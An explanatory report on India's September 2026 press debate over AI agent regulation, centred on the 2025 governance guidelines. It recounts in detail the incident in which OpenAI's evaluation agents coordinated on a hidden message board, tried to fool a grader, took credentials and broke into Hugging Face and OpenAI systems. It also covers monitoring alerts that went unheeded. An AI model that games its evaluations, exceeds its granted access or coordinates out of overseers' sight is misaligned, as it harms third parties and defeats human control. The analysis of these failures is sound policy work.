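# Indian press debate on AI agent safety and guardrails, September 2026

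## The three articles and India's AI rules in September 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal with limited human direction. In the summer of 2026, agents at several leading AI companies got out of their test environments (also called sandboxes), the closed-off computer systems in which companies train and evaluate models. In the best-known case, in July, agents that the American company OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. India had no general AI law at the time. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had released a non-binding framework, the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, in November 2025.

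Writers asked in three newspaper articles whether that was enough. The New Indian Express published an opinion article by B. Ravindran and Jayat Joshi, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026), on 20 September. The Free Press Journal published Patralekha Chatterjee's analysis, *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* (2026), the same day. Business Standard published Shivani Shinde's feature from Mumbai, *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), on 23 September.

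All three are bylined articles rather than editorials, so none commits its newspaper to a position. They also make no joint demand. Ravindran, Joshi and Chatterjee want stronger safeguards, while Shinde set out a disagreement, mostly through two people in the industry, and left it unresolved. In mid-August, Founding Fuel's *How Rogue AI Agents Could Blindside India* (2026) had already asked whether India's capacity to govern agents was keeping pace with its rush to use them.

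### What each article argues

Ravindran and Joshi ask why a company was running such an intense swarm of agents in a container too weak to hold it. They point to money, saying that investors had funded the most advanced AI development on the promise of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). They think most commentary on the escapes missed this, with some people saying the machines "went rogue" and others that they only did what their training rewarded. For India, they want independent checks on AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, and tiered access, meaning rules that give different users different levels of AI capability according to risk. They accept the design of the existing guidelines but say the guidelines lack staff, "an operational layer of experts" whose daily job is to measure, monitor and inspect.

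If the trouble starts in unchecked training runs at companies abroad, no Indian rule will stop it there, so the proposed measures don't quite fit the diagnosis. They make more sense as a way for India to notice trouble and limit it on arrival. A month later, *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) took roughly that approach, restating the same demands with an emphasis on evaluation, monitoring and investigation inside India.

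Chatterjee argues that safety is part of the infrastructure a country needs to use AI at scale. She is responding to a common fear in India that too much talk of risk will slow innovation and keep the country from becoming an AI power. In her view, skipping safety can hinder adoption, because failures matter more as systems become more autonomous. She cites the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, who had called AI a double-edged sword and warned of cyberattacks, fraud and election interference, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly.

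Shinde's feature is about whether increasingly capable systems need binding oversight or whether industry standards and existing regulation are enough. Srinivas Padmanabhuni told Business Standard that the most capable and the riskiest systems need an independent regulator with power over the companies that make them. Chetan Mangalwedhe would keep rules on the models themselves voluntary for now, but wants binding rules for organisations that use AI in areas such as hiring, credit, insurance or public services. Both want India to get better at testing AI, and they disagree more about whom the law should bind than about what to do first.

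### Who the authors and experts are

Much of the New Indian Express article's weight comes from the signature of Balaraman Ravindran, who led the drafting of the government's AI guidelines. Ten months after their release, the article called for more than they provide. An annexure to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* lists Ravindran as chairman of the drafting committee that MeitY set up in July 2025, and as a member of the earlier sub-committee that wrote the first draft. He attended the launch, according to MeitY's notice. He is a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, where he heads the Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI and the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), according to CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance*.

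In *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity*, Warrier (2026) interviewed him for the news site Rediff ten days after his article appeared. He does not expect AI to destroy humanity. He told her his biggest fear is that people will rush to deploy AI before it is ready. That fear is as much about users and buyers as about laboratories, which fits India because it mostly buys its AI.

Less is on record about his co-author. Students For Liberty's undated author page *Jayat Joshi* credits a writer of that name with an integrated master's degree in development studies from IIT Madras.

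The experts the journalists quote come from law and industry. Prashant Mali, Chatterjee's main Indian source, is an AI and privacy lawyer in Mumbai. Padmanabhuni is chief technology officer of AiEnsured and describes himself as a specialist in AI governance, safety and testing. A legal duty to test would presumably bring work to people in his field, though that is no reason to dismiss him. Mangalwedhe is founder and chief executive of TalentiFi-X.

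### Agents and chatbots, developers and deployers

A chatbot's user decides what to do with its reply, so a bad answer usually has to get past a person before it does any damage. An agent takes the steps itself. If asked about a software fault, it can open the files, change them, run the program and try again until the fault is gone, where a chatbot would only suggest code. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who points out that agents plan and act with credentials and internet access, and may work on a problem for hours or days. In his view, more autonomy means less oversight.

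The same underlying model can power either. The difference is mostly in the tools the model can call, the passwords it holds, and how long it runs before anybody looks. This is why Mali, speaking to Chatterjee, wants the next generation of rules to cover what AI can do on its own as well as the content it produces. Rules on deepfakes or misinformation deal with output, so they do little about a system that logs in somewhere it shouldn't.

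The debate also depends on the distinction between developers, which train AI models, and deployers, which put models or agents to use, often ones that somebody else built. If a bank in Mumbai builds a loan-processing agent on an American company's model, the American company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. The developer decides how to train and test the model and when to release it, while the bank decides which customer records the agent can read and which decisions need a human signature. Rules can therefore apply at the model layer (training and release) or at the deployment layer (use in a particular service). An Indian regulator can enforce rules on the bank far more easily than on the American company.

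Almost everyone in the debate agrees that India mainly uses frontier models built elsewhere. The companies that train these models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are mostly American, with Chinese rivals. India has a programme to build its own models. By August 2025, according to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the government was supporting four startups in a first phase and offering researchers and companies more than 38,000 specialised AI chips at subsidised rates. But Mangalwedhe described the country to Business Standard as "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models", and analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) thought India's more immediate concern was wider adoption and managing its consequences.

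Mangalwedhe sees this as a reason not to pass a blanket AI law, which would hardly affect the companies that train frontier models but would burden Indian startups and global capability centres (the Indian offices where multinationals do much of their technology work). The same fact worries Mali. He told Chatterjee that India may not be building frontier models but can become the victim of one, so a country that cares about digital sovereignty needs its own command of AI safety. Padmanabhuni is concerned that a model a foreign company has tested for its home market may still fail in India. He told Business Standard that tests should account for Indian languages, regional accents, gender, caste, religion and income.

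Harm can reach India without an Indian deployer, although both lessons assume there is one. Hugging Face had not deployed the agents that broke into it, and a similar case came to light in India in October. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency, disclosed that models under research and evaluation had reached the live systems of Indian organisations, as Ravindran and Joshi recount. Goswamy (2026), in *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace*, calls it the first cyber incident India has disclosed in which an AI agent, not a person, carried out the attack. The organisations had neither developed nor deployed the agents, and rules that bind only Indian deployers would not have stopped the attack, though stricter security at those organisations might have.

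### The November 2025 guidelines

The guidelines took about two years to write. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser. A sub-committee produced a draft, which MeitY published in January 2025. The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. Ravindran's committee then reviewed them and wrote the final text, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025. *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines*, by three lawyers (Mandal, Neema and Jain, 2025), describes the result as a "lightweight" approach.

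It starts from seven principles, or sutras, which the committee adapted from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank:

- Trust is the foundation: without it, innovation and adoption will stagnate.
- People first: humans should, as far as possible, keep final control of AI systems.
- Innovation over restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
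- Fairness and equity: developers and deployers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate.
- Accountability: responsibility should follow an organisation's function, the risk of harm and the care it took.
- Understandable by design: users and regulators should get explanations they can follow.
- Safety, resilience and sustainability: systems should withstand shocks, detect anomalies and give early warning.

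Two of these principles bear directly on the September debate. The principle on trust is close to Chatterjee's thesis, so she agrees with official policy that trust matters but disagrees about how much safety work it takes to earn it. The principle on innovation applies only "all other things being equal", and the committee did not spell out what would make them unequal, so anyone who wants binding rules can argue that the summer's escapes did.

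For institutions, the committee proposed a small permanent body called the AI Governance Group, with the Principal Scientific Adviser in the chair and members from ministries and regulators, to coordinate policy across government. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which already existed, would supply research, draft standards and testing. The committee did not propose a new regulator with enforcement powers of its own: enforcement would stay with the bodies that already police each sector, such as the RBI for banks. MeitY remains the lead ministry, with the double task of promoting AI and overseeing its regulation. (The coordinating body has apparently taken a more political shape since. Claw Times, relaying the Economic Times, reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, will chair it.)

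The committee gave several reasons for not proposing an AI law, mainly that India's existing laws already covered many AI harms. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person, and the data protection act applies to a company that trains a model on personal data without consent. The committee also preferred to govern the uses of AI, sector by sector, rather than the underlying technology. It put economic development and wide adoption first "at this stage", and advised regulators against licences and mandatory approvals unless they were necessary. Voluntary standards could be introduced sooner and changed faster, and could produce evidence for binding rules later.

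An annexure to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* lists seven kinds of harm and the existing laws that cover them: AI-made sexual images of children, deepfake impersonation, training on personal data without consent, misleading advertisements for AI services, use of copyright material without permission, market manipulation with trading algorithms, and discrimination in hiring. The list doesn't include an agent that exceeds its instructions and enters someone else's computer system. The committee offered the list as an illustration, so the omission doesn't prove there is a gap in the law. But the list suggests which harms most concerned the drafters in 2025, and most of these involve a person misusing AI or a company being careless with it.

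The committee did list loss of control among its six main categories of risk, though, and it warned that AI systems might create covert protocols or work together in ways that amplify security problems. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents were leaving one another notes on an internal server. The committee recommended monitoring standards, audit trails and human review at critical decision points, with automatic circuit breakers where a system moves too fast for people to follow, as in high-speed trading. These measures are sensible for a power company or a bank to use with its own agents, but they are not binding, and a human reviewer in India has no say over a test in an American laboratory.

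Amlan Mohanty, the guidelines' lead writer, returned to the problem in March 2026, before the escapes became public, in a working paper published through Ravindran's centre. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty 2026) is about "cascading risks" and "coordinated action".

Some of what Ravindran and Joshi asked for in September would strengthen measures already in the guidelines. The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies would report voluntarily and without the threat of penalties. Ravindran and Joshi want reporting to be mandatory. They also want independent checks by people who do this work full-time, whereas the committee assigned testing to the Safety Institute and listed outside audits among the voluntary measures. Their call for tiered access goes further, since the committee proposed no limits on who may use advanced models.

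Ravindran can accept all of this and still stand by his own document. The committee wrote that a separate law was not needed "given the current assessment of risks", expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matured, and put new laws for emerging risks in its long-term plan. It did not say what would count as maturity or which event should prompt a new assessment. According to Business Standard's summary in September, the government saw no reason to slow India's AI efforts, which it said were about applications and models suited to people's needs.

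## The AI agent incidents the articles cite

Most of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face incident comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote a technical account of what its agents had done and what it planned to change. The other report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and is mostly about how the agents worked together and why. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could strike out confidential details.

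OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. METR's brief covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Fortune (2026) gives the period simply as 7 to 13 July. METR can therefore vouch for much of what follows about the attack, but information about the events before and after it comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### Warning signs in May and June

The incident began on 8 May, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task during a training run. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access to open them. While looking for a workaround, it left a file on an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. Four days later, another agent, which lacked a protein database file, guessed that some other agent might have it and left a note on the server asking for it. More agents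 found the notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using it to reach the internet.

OpenAI staff saw parts of this as it happened. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and going online against the rules. On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation and the message board. The on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

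It went on for another week, until the agents' traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. Responders then found signs of an administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and rebuilt it. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

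The evaluation that led to the attack was ExploitGym, a set of 898 puzzles that each give a model a known software flaw to turn into a working attack. OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on them. About 95% of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its filters against hacking switched off so that the test would measure its full ability.

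ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the puzzles are impossible to solve in the intended way, and OpenAI counted 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the set but 93% of the puzzles that agents discussed on the message board.

A new message board appeared on the rebuilt server on 8 July. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one agent reasoned on finding it. The activity METR describes after that resembled a large, disorderly research project. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited volunteers for risky experiments and set up a system of holds and vetoes. Some eventually began signing their messages cryptographically because any agent could post under another's name.

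The agents were trying to get passing marks on puzzles they could not solve. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers without solving the puzzles. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they assumed a grader would check their records and disqualify any answer reached by the wrong method. Over the next few days they put much of their effort into fooling this grader. METR's understanding is that OpenAI never ran such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

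The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly to look for records of earlier runs. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's production machines, and hundreds of others had stopped their other work to join in. By OpenAI's count, they took under 13 hours to get from initial access to one machine to administrative access across several clusters. They copied credentials, four private code repositories and some private data. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running all at once, which METR could not explain. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

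### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face was the first to go public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion that an AI agent system had carried out "end to end". The company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July agents got into OpenAI's own research computers. Some of them ran on another unreleased model, and they regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. The agents took control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, more than two and a half hours before the agents read the secrets. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37.

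While cleaning up, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to a break-in, which is how OpenAI learned that it had attacked the company. The blogger Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI (2026) made its part public on 21 July.

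### Checking the New Indian Express figures

Shivam (2026) had already summarised both reports for Business Standard in late August. Ravindran and Joshi's article goes into more detail, and most of its numbers are accurate. The "nearly 900" puzzles numbered 898, and the fifth that no model had solved was 22%. The figures of about 1,200 agents, some 700 attackers and more than 70,000 messages come from METR, although METR's message total includes at least 6,000 files.

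Getting into Hugging Face's systems took about three days from the start of the message board, not the "around five days" that Ravindran and Joshi give. Their figure fits the whole episode, from the first messages on 8 July to the lockout on 13 July.

The claim that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure has the weakest support. Hugging Face's disclosure says only that it rebuilt "the compromised nodes". The fraction appears in a course description from a cybersecurity training organisation, SANS's *SEC536*, which attributes it to Hugging Face and seems to draw on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). Even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean that agents had taken over a third of the company's machines. According to SANS, the team rebuilt so much because it could not tell stray benchmark code from real malicious software.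 (SANS also relays Hugging Face's assurance that the intruder took no user data. OpenAI's later report describes agents downloading a private 731 MB file from a user's account.)

OpenAI took closer to ten weeks than the supposed two months to get a full picture. The first note on the server dates from 12 May, and OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. Nobody at OpenAI recognised the attack itself for nine days.

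Ravindran and Joshi make an important error when they write that OpenAI noticed the agents "only when they crashed the server". Staff had seen the message board in May and again in June. Business Standard's feature makes a smaller error. It calls the message board external, but the main one was on OpenAI's own server.

### Other cases at OpenAI and elsewhere

In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected behaviour. According to Business Standard, they included models that hid their mistakes, obtained credentials without authorisation and communicated between environments OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) put the total at 19 incidents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Australia's government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal.

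Nineteen cases could mean that OpenAI's agents misbehave unusually often, or that OpenAI searched its records harder than other companies did and published more of what it found. The dates slightly favour the second explanation, since they suggest that OpenAI found many of the cases by searching old records after July.

Ravindran and Joshi say that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all had versions of such incidents. The claim is well supported for Anthropic, which checked for similar incidents after the Hugging Face one and found three unrelated cases of its own, as Fortune (2026) reported in early August. The evidence is weaker for Google DeepMind and Meta. METR mentions in a footnote that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, but it doesn't name the companies. The claim may well be true of all four companies, but it is safer to cite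 it only for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Rogue agents, rewarded agents and the missing piece

Ravindran and Joshi say that nobody was watching the agents and that commercial pressure lay behind their training. In their view, the argument over whether the agents went rogue or only did what training had rewarded leaves out both points.

OpenAI and METR disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked so that they could trick it. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak hour, 97 listed access to the grader or information about it among their reasons, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts. An AI model sorted these reasons, METR had no time to check the results closely, and the two motives were often hard to separate. Ravindran and Joshi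 follow METR, but their argument would change little under OpenAI's account, since in both the agents were trying to get marks they had not earned.

The reward explanation accounts well for how the agents came to behave this way. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that training had rewarded agents for cheating or breaking into parts of their environment. Both behaviours became more common as training went on. Reward accounts less well for what happened in July, when some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. OpenAI's best guess is that it had trained its models to work in teams, and that they kept doing so when it had given them no team. METR could not test this because its brief did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

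The agents' behavior looks much more like cheating that got out of hand than like a revolt, although "rogue" is a tempting label because they knew they were out of bounds. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", one of them reasoned. METR looked at 533 agents that were already on the message board before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in. Across all the transcripts, it found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. But it also found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. When they tried to doctor their own records, they were trying to fool the automated grader. One agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a dataset, and another vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering.

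But METR's account has a weakness, which it acknowledges at length. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. METR did not catch them lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

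Ravindran and Joshi are half right about monitoring. They write that once the safeguards were off, as they have to be in a test of raw ability, there was nothing left to observe the agents. Such a test does require turning off the filters that block hacking, but not the monitoring, and OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts in June and twice in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more accurately that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI had no system that read the agents' reasoning during research runs, because it had concentrated such systems on its staff's use of coding agents. It says that the current version of its system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

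The June alert is more worrying than a gap in monitoring would be, because people investigated it, understood roughly what the agents were doing, and let the run continue. A legal duty to monitor would not have changed that decision, but a rule about when to stop a test might have. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for its most severe alerts. The teams on call are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

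Commercial pressure is harder to check because neither August report examines it. METR's questions were about the models, the agents and the test, while OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, in effect blaming misjudgement. Both explanations could be true, because a company in a hurry has less time to discover that its assumptions are wrong. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, two days after responders had found the break-in. OpenAI could have been in a hurry, or it could have closed the hole it knew about and thought the problem was over. Internal records of who wanted the tests running again, and why, would help settle the question, and California's lawsuit against the company may reveal some of them.

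### Warnings and resignations

Chatterjee instead cites what people inside the AI companies have said and done. Her main evidence is an essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei added that progress would still seem fast, and that developers would have to use the extra time wisely. Chatterjee also mentions a much weaker commitment from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has spoken of managing the risks of more capable systems.

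Amodei's statement lends some support to what Ravindran and Joshi say about money. If the head of a leading developer thinks the whole field is moving too fast, then something besides his own judgement is setting the pace, most likely competition. He is also one of the competitors, and how much a slowdown would cost his company depends on who else has to slow down.

The resignations are harder to explain by self-interest. According to Chatterjee, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought things were heading somewhere dangerous and refused to make money from it. He reportedly left two months before his company stock would have paid out. She writes that people at other organisations resigned over similar worries, but doesn't name them. Giving up money is good evidence that a person is sincere but weaker evidence that he is right, and an Indian regulator can't learn from it which systems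 are dangerous or what to do about them.

### What carries over to systems in use in India

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested without the instructions and filters that OpenAI puts around its products. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model in ExploitGym would try to break into computers outside its task. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the setup and instructions used in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. The July attack therefore doesn't show that a customer-service agent at an Indian bank is likely to start attacking other companies.

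These figures are only partly reassuring. They come from OpenAI, and the effectiveness of its safeguards was also outside METR's brief. The figures describe OpenAI's own products, and an Indian company that builds its own agent on the same model will write its own instructions, so it can't assume the same drop. OpenAI recommends a mode in Codex in which a second model reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. The company says this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs it tested, but the mode helps only the customers who use it.

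One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. It accounted for only about 5% of the attacking agents, but one of those agents ran code on a Hugging Face production machine. Indian companies could therefore build on a model that had this skill, and the setup around the model did most to keep the skill in check.

For an ordinary office, the events in May are probably a better guide than those in July. The May events began with a missing file and a spreadsheet full of links that the agent could not open, problems that agents in Indian companies must run into every day. OpenAI found that its agents turned to improper methods more often when the task was hard and when they had longer to work on it. This suggests that deployers should worry about an agent that has been stuck for hours and still holds useful passwords. Reports about a developer's training and testing can't show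 how often agents go wrong like this in everyday use.

The risk from other people's agents is easier to establish, since both Hugging Face and the Indian organisations in CERT-In's October disclosure encountered it. Hugging Face is a technology company and used AI software to sort security alerts, but the agents were still in its systems for most of a weekend before it shut them out. A state electricity board or a district hospital would probably take longer to do so.

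## Binding oversight: developers, deployers or both

Srinivas Padmanabhuni and Chetan Mangalwedhe, the two industry figures in Business Standard's feature, both want some binding law but disagree about whom it should bind first. Padmanabhuni would give a regulator power over developers now. Mangalwedhe would bind deployers first and leave developers to voluntary rules until one of two conditions is met.

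### Padmanabhuni's regulator

Padmanabhuni would keep voluntary standards for low-risk applications and set binding requirements for high-risk and frontier AI. To enforce the requirements, he wants "an independent regulator with actual teeth" that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes, and delay the release of unsafe systems.

The Hugging Face incident suggests what these powers would add. OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation, whereas a regulator with the power to investigate would have set its own. If told about the alert, the regulator could also have asked in June why the evaluation was still running.

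His two categories overlap. A shop that uses a frontier model to write product descriptions falls into both, because its application is low-risk but the model is a frontier one. The sensible reading is that the developer would have to meet the binding rules for the model, while the shop would stay under voluntary standards. A law would have to spell this out, or the binding rules could apply to many small businesses.

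### Mangalwedhe's rules for deployers

Mangalwedhe would start with binding rules for uses such as credit, hiring and public services. He told Business Standard that his answer would change when an Indian laboratory trains a model at frontier scale, or when a system deployed in India causes systemic harm in credit, hiring, health or critical infrastructure.

The government would probably know in advance about the first Indian frontier model, since it subsidises the chips that Indian developers train on. The difficulty is defining "frontier". Frontier models keep improving, so a threshold fixed in law would soon cover ordinary models, while one that rose with the best foreign models might never cover an Indian model.

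The second condition is more troubling because it requires the harm to happen first. That harm may also be hard to detect. A person refused a loan by a faulty system sees one refusal, and only someone with the records of thousands of applicants can see a pattern. Unless deployers have to keep such records and show them to an authority, the harm could continue for a long time before anyone recognised it as systemic.

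On a strict reading, the condition also leaves out attacks from abroad, such as the one CERT-In disclosed in October. Mangalwedhe spoke before that disclosure and might well add such cases now.

### Mali's argument about autonomy

Prashant Mali, whom Chatterjee quotes, calls for rules based on what an AI system can do by itself. Suppose a bank has two assistants that run on the same model. One drafts loan refusal letters for an officer to sign, while the other sends them without review. A rule about AI in credit would treat the two alike, but Mali's approach would impose stricter duties for the second.

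Developers and deployers both shape what an agent can do, so Mali's argument doesn't settle whom the law should bind. It is more useful as a second measure of risk, alongside the sector in which an organisation uses the system.

Binding oversight would be hard to enforce. An officer who approves 300 of an agent's decisions a day is formally in charge of every one, but may be reading almost none of them. That officer would still comply with a rule that required only human sign-off.

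### The government's case against slowing down

The government's best-known statement from September was about whether India should slow its AI work, not whether binding oversight should apply to developers, deployers or both. On the 21st, unnamed IT ministry officials told the Press Trust of India that the country would not slow down because "We are not at the frontier end of it" (Business Standard, *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, 2026). They reasoned that the calls for a pause were about frontier models, and that India was working on applications and so had nothing it needed to pause.

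Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) presents India's task as building computing capacity, models and safeguards, which a general pause would delay. The argument is convincing for Indian research, since pausing it would not have strengthened a sandbox in California.

But the argument has little bearing on whether to regulate the use of AI, and the officials did not claim otherwise. They said they were concerned about safety and were already tightening the rules on reporting cyber incidents. A few days earlier, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said that regulation has a role in every new technology, mainly to keep users safe. He thought AI was harder to make safe than nuclear technology, whose dangers are physical and easier to imagine.

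The distinction between applications and frontier models is the weak point. An Indian bank's lending application may be just a foreign frontier model with a loan form added, in which case the bank gets the model's faults as well as its abilities.

Vaishnaw went further on 8 October, when he said the time had come to regulate AI and promised a consultation paper that would put safety first. Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) reports that deepfakes would be a key focus, which is closer to regulating AI-generated content than to Mali's concern. In November he again described India's goal as becoming the world's AI application capital, according to Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026).

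He had promised the consultation paper within a month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that it was late and that the ministry had cited advanced models as a reason. This is hard to reconcile with the view that frontier AI is mainly other countries' concern.

### The case for industry standards

Business Standard reported that frontier developers want their own industry body to set standards. Their case is reasonable, because their engineers know the systems better than any ministry does, and a company that adopts a standard can apply it in all its laboratories, including those that Indian law can't reach.

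Industry bodies can also move quickly. At the end of October the Data Security Council of India published a guide to liability for AI agents, to help companies understand how existing law applies when several suppliers are involved. The guide is a discussion paper open for comment, according to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026), so it is not binding, but it gave companies some guidance while the government's paper was late.

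Large suppliers like the present arrangement. IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026) reports that Sandip Patel, who heads IBM in India and South Asia, called the arrangement "very smart" because it does not stifle innovation and investment. He also called AI governance critical. IBM sells AI to companies that would have to comply with any new rules, so his praise is weak evidence that the approach keeps people safe.

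Padmanabhuni accepts that industry bodies can agree on common benchmarks and on standards for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. But he argues that they can't hold their members to account, and that without authority they become "more of a coordination forum" than a means of governing. The June alert at OpenAI supports his argument, since an outside body with no powers could not have overruled the staff who let the run continue.

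Competition law may be a further obstacle, because rival companies that agree to hold back their models could face accusations of collusion. In September, Business Standard ran a headline about an American antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow down. Whatever the merits of that suit, a delayed release is probably the hardest thing for an industry body to arrange. A public regulator would have a stronger legal basis for ordering the same delay.

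Standards written abroad may also miss problems that matter in India. In Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026), experts called for India-specific rules on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other AI risks.

### An Indian bank with a foreign agent

A Mumbai bank might buy a loan-screening agent from an American developer. The agent would read each application, collect the credit record, ask for missing papers, and then either reject the applicant or pass the file to a loan officer. Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the RBI, has said that AI can approve loans that people would have turned down, according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*. Keeping such systems out would therefore hurt some borrowers as well as the bank.

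Suppose that after the developer updates the model, the agent starts rejecting more applicants who write in Marathi. Later it gets stuck on a file with a missing document and uses a stored password to look for the document in another lender's system.

The duties and powers would be roughly as follows. Neither man has published a draft law, so parts of the last two columns are inference.

| | 2025 guidelines, with RBI supervision | Padmanabhuni's regulator | Mangalwedhe's scheme |
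|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Voluntary measures | Test the model on demand and fix faults | Voluntary measures |
| Bank's duty | Follow RBI guidance and answer for the agent's results | Meet binding requirements, if credit counts as high-risk | Meet binding rules on AI in credit |
| When it applies | Before use, after changes and at regular intervals | Before release, during use and after an incident | When the bank puts the agent to use |
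| What an authority can do | The RBI can examine the bank and press it to act | Demand tests, investigate, order fixes and delay release | Enforce the rules against the bank, probably through the RBI |

Mondaq's *Why India's new AI guidelines matter to every business* explains that MeitY's 2025 guidelines cover deployers such as banks as well as developers. The guidelines are voluntary for both, so each can choose whether to publish transparency reports and set up a way for customers to complain. Red-teaming and human oversight of high-risk uses are also voluntary, according to the market-news site NiftyTrader.

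The RBI expects much more of the bank. Under the June draft of its *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), a lender is accountable for the results of every model it uses, whoever built it, and should independently validate outside models even if the supplier provides a certificate. The final version, issued on 3 December, keeps both points, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). Singapore also holds financial firms accountable for AI they buy, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports.

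The draft is fairly specific about problems like the Marathi one. It says the bank should check for unfair treatment of particular groups, and should validate and approve the model again after any material change. The RBI named supplier updates as a separate risk. The draft also says customers should know they are dealing with AI and be able to ask for a person, and that the bank should have some way to switch the system off.

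The draft addresses the unauthorised look at another lender's files less directly. It calls for access controls and safeguards on connections to outside systems, and for banks to consider a system's autonomy when they rate its risk. That last point is close to what Mali wants. But the draft is mainly about models that produce results for people to use, and it doesn't mention agents by name. American regulators, by contrast, left generative and agentic AI out of the model risk guidance they revised in April, according to Regulatory Council's compliance blog post *Bank AI Audits*.

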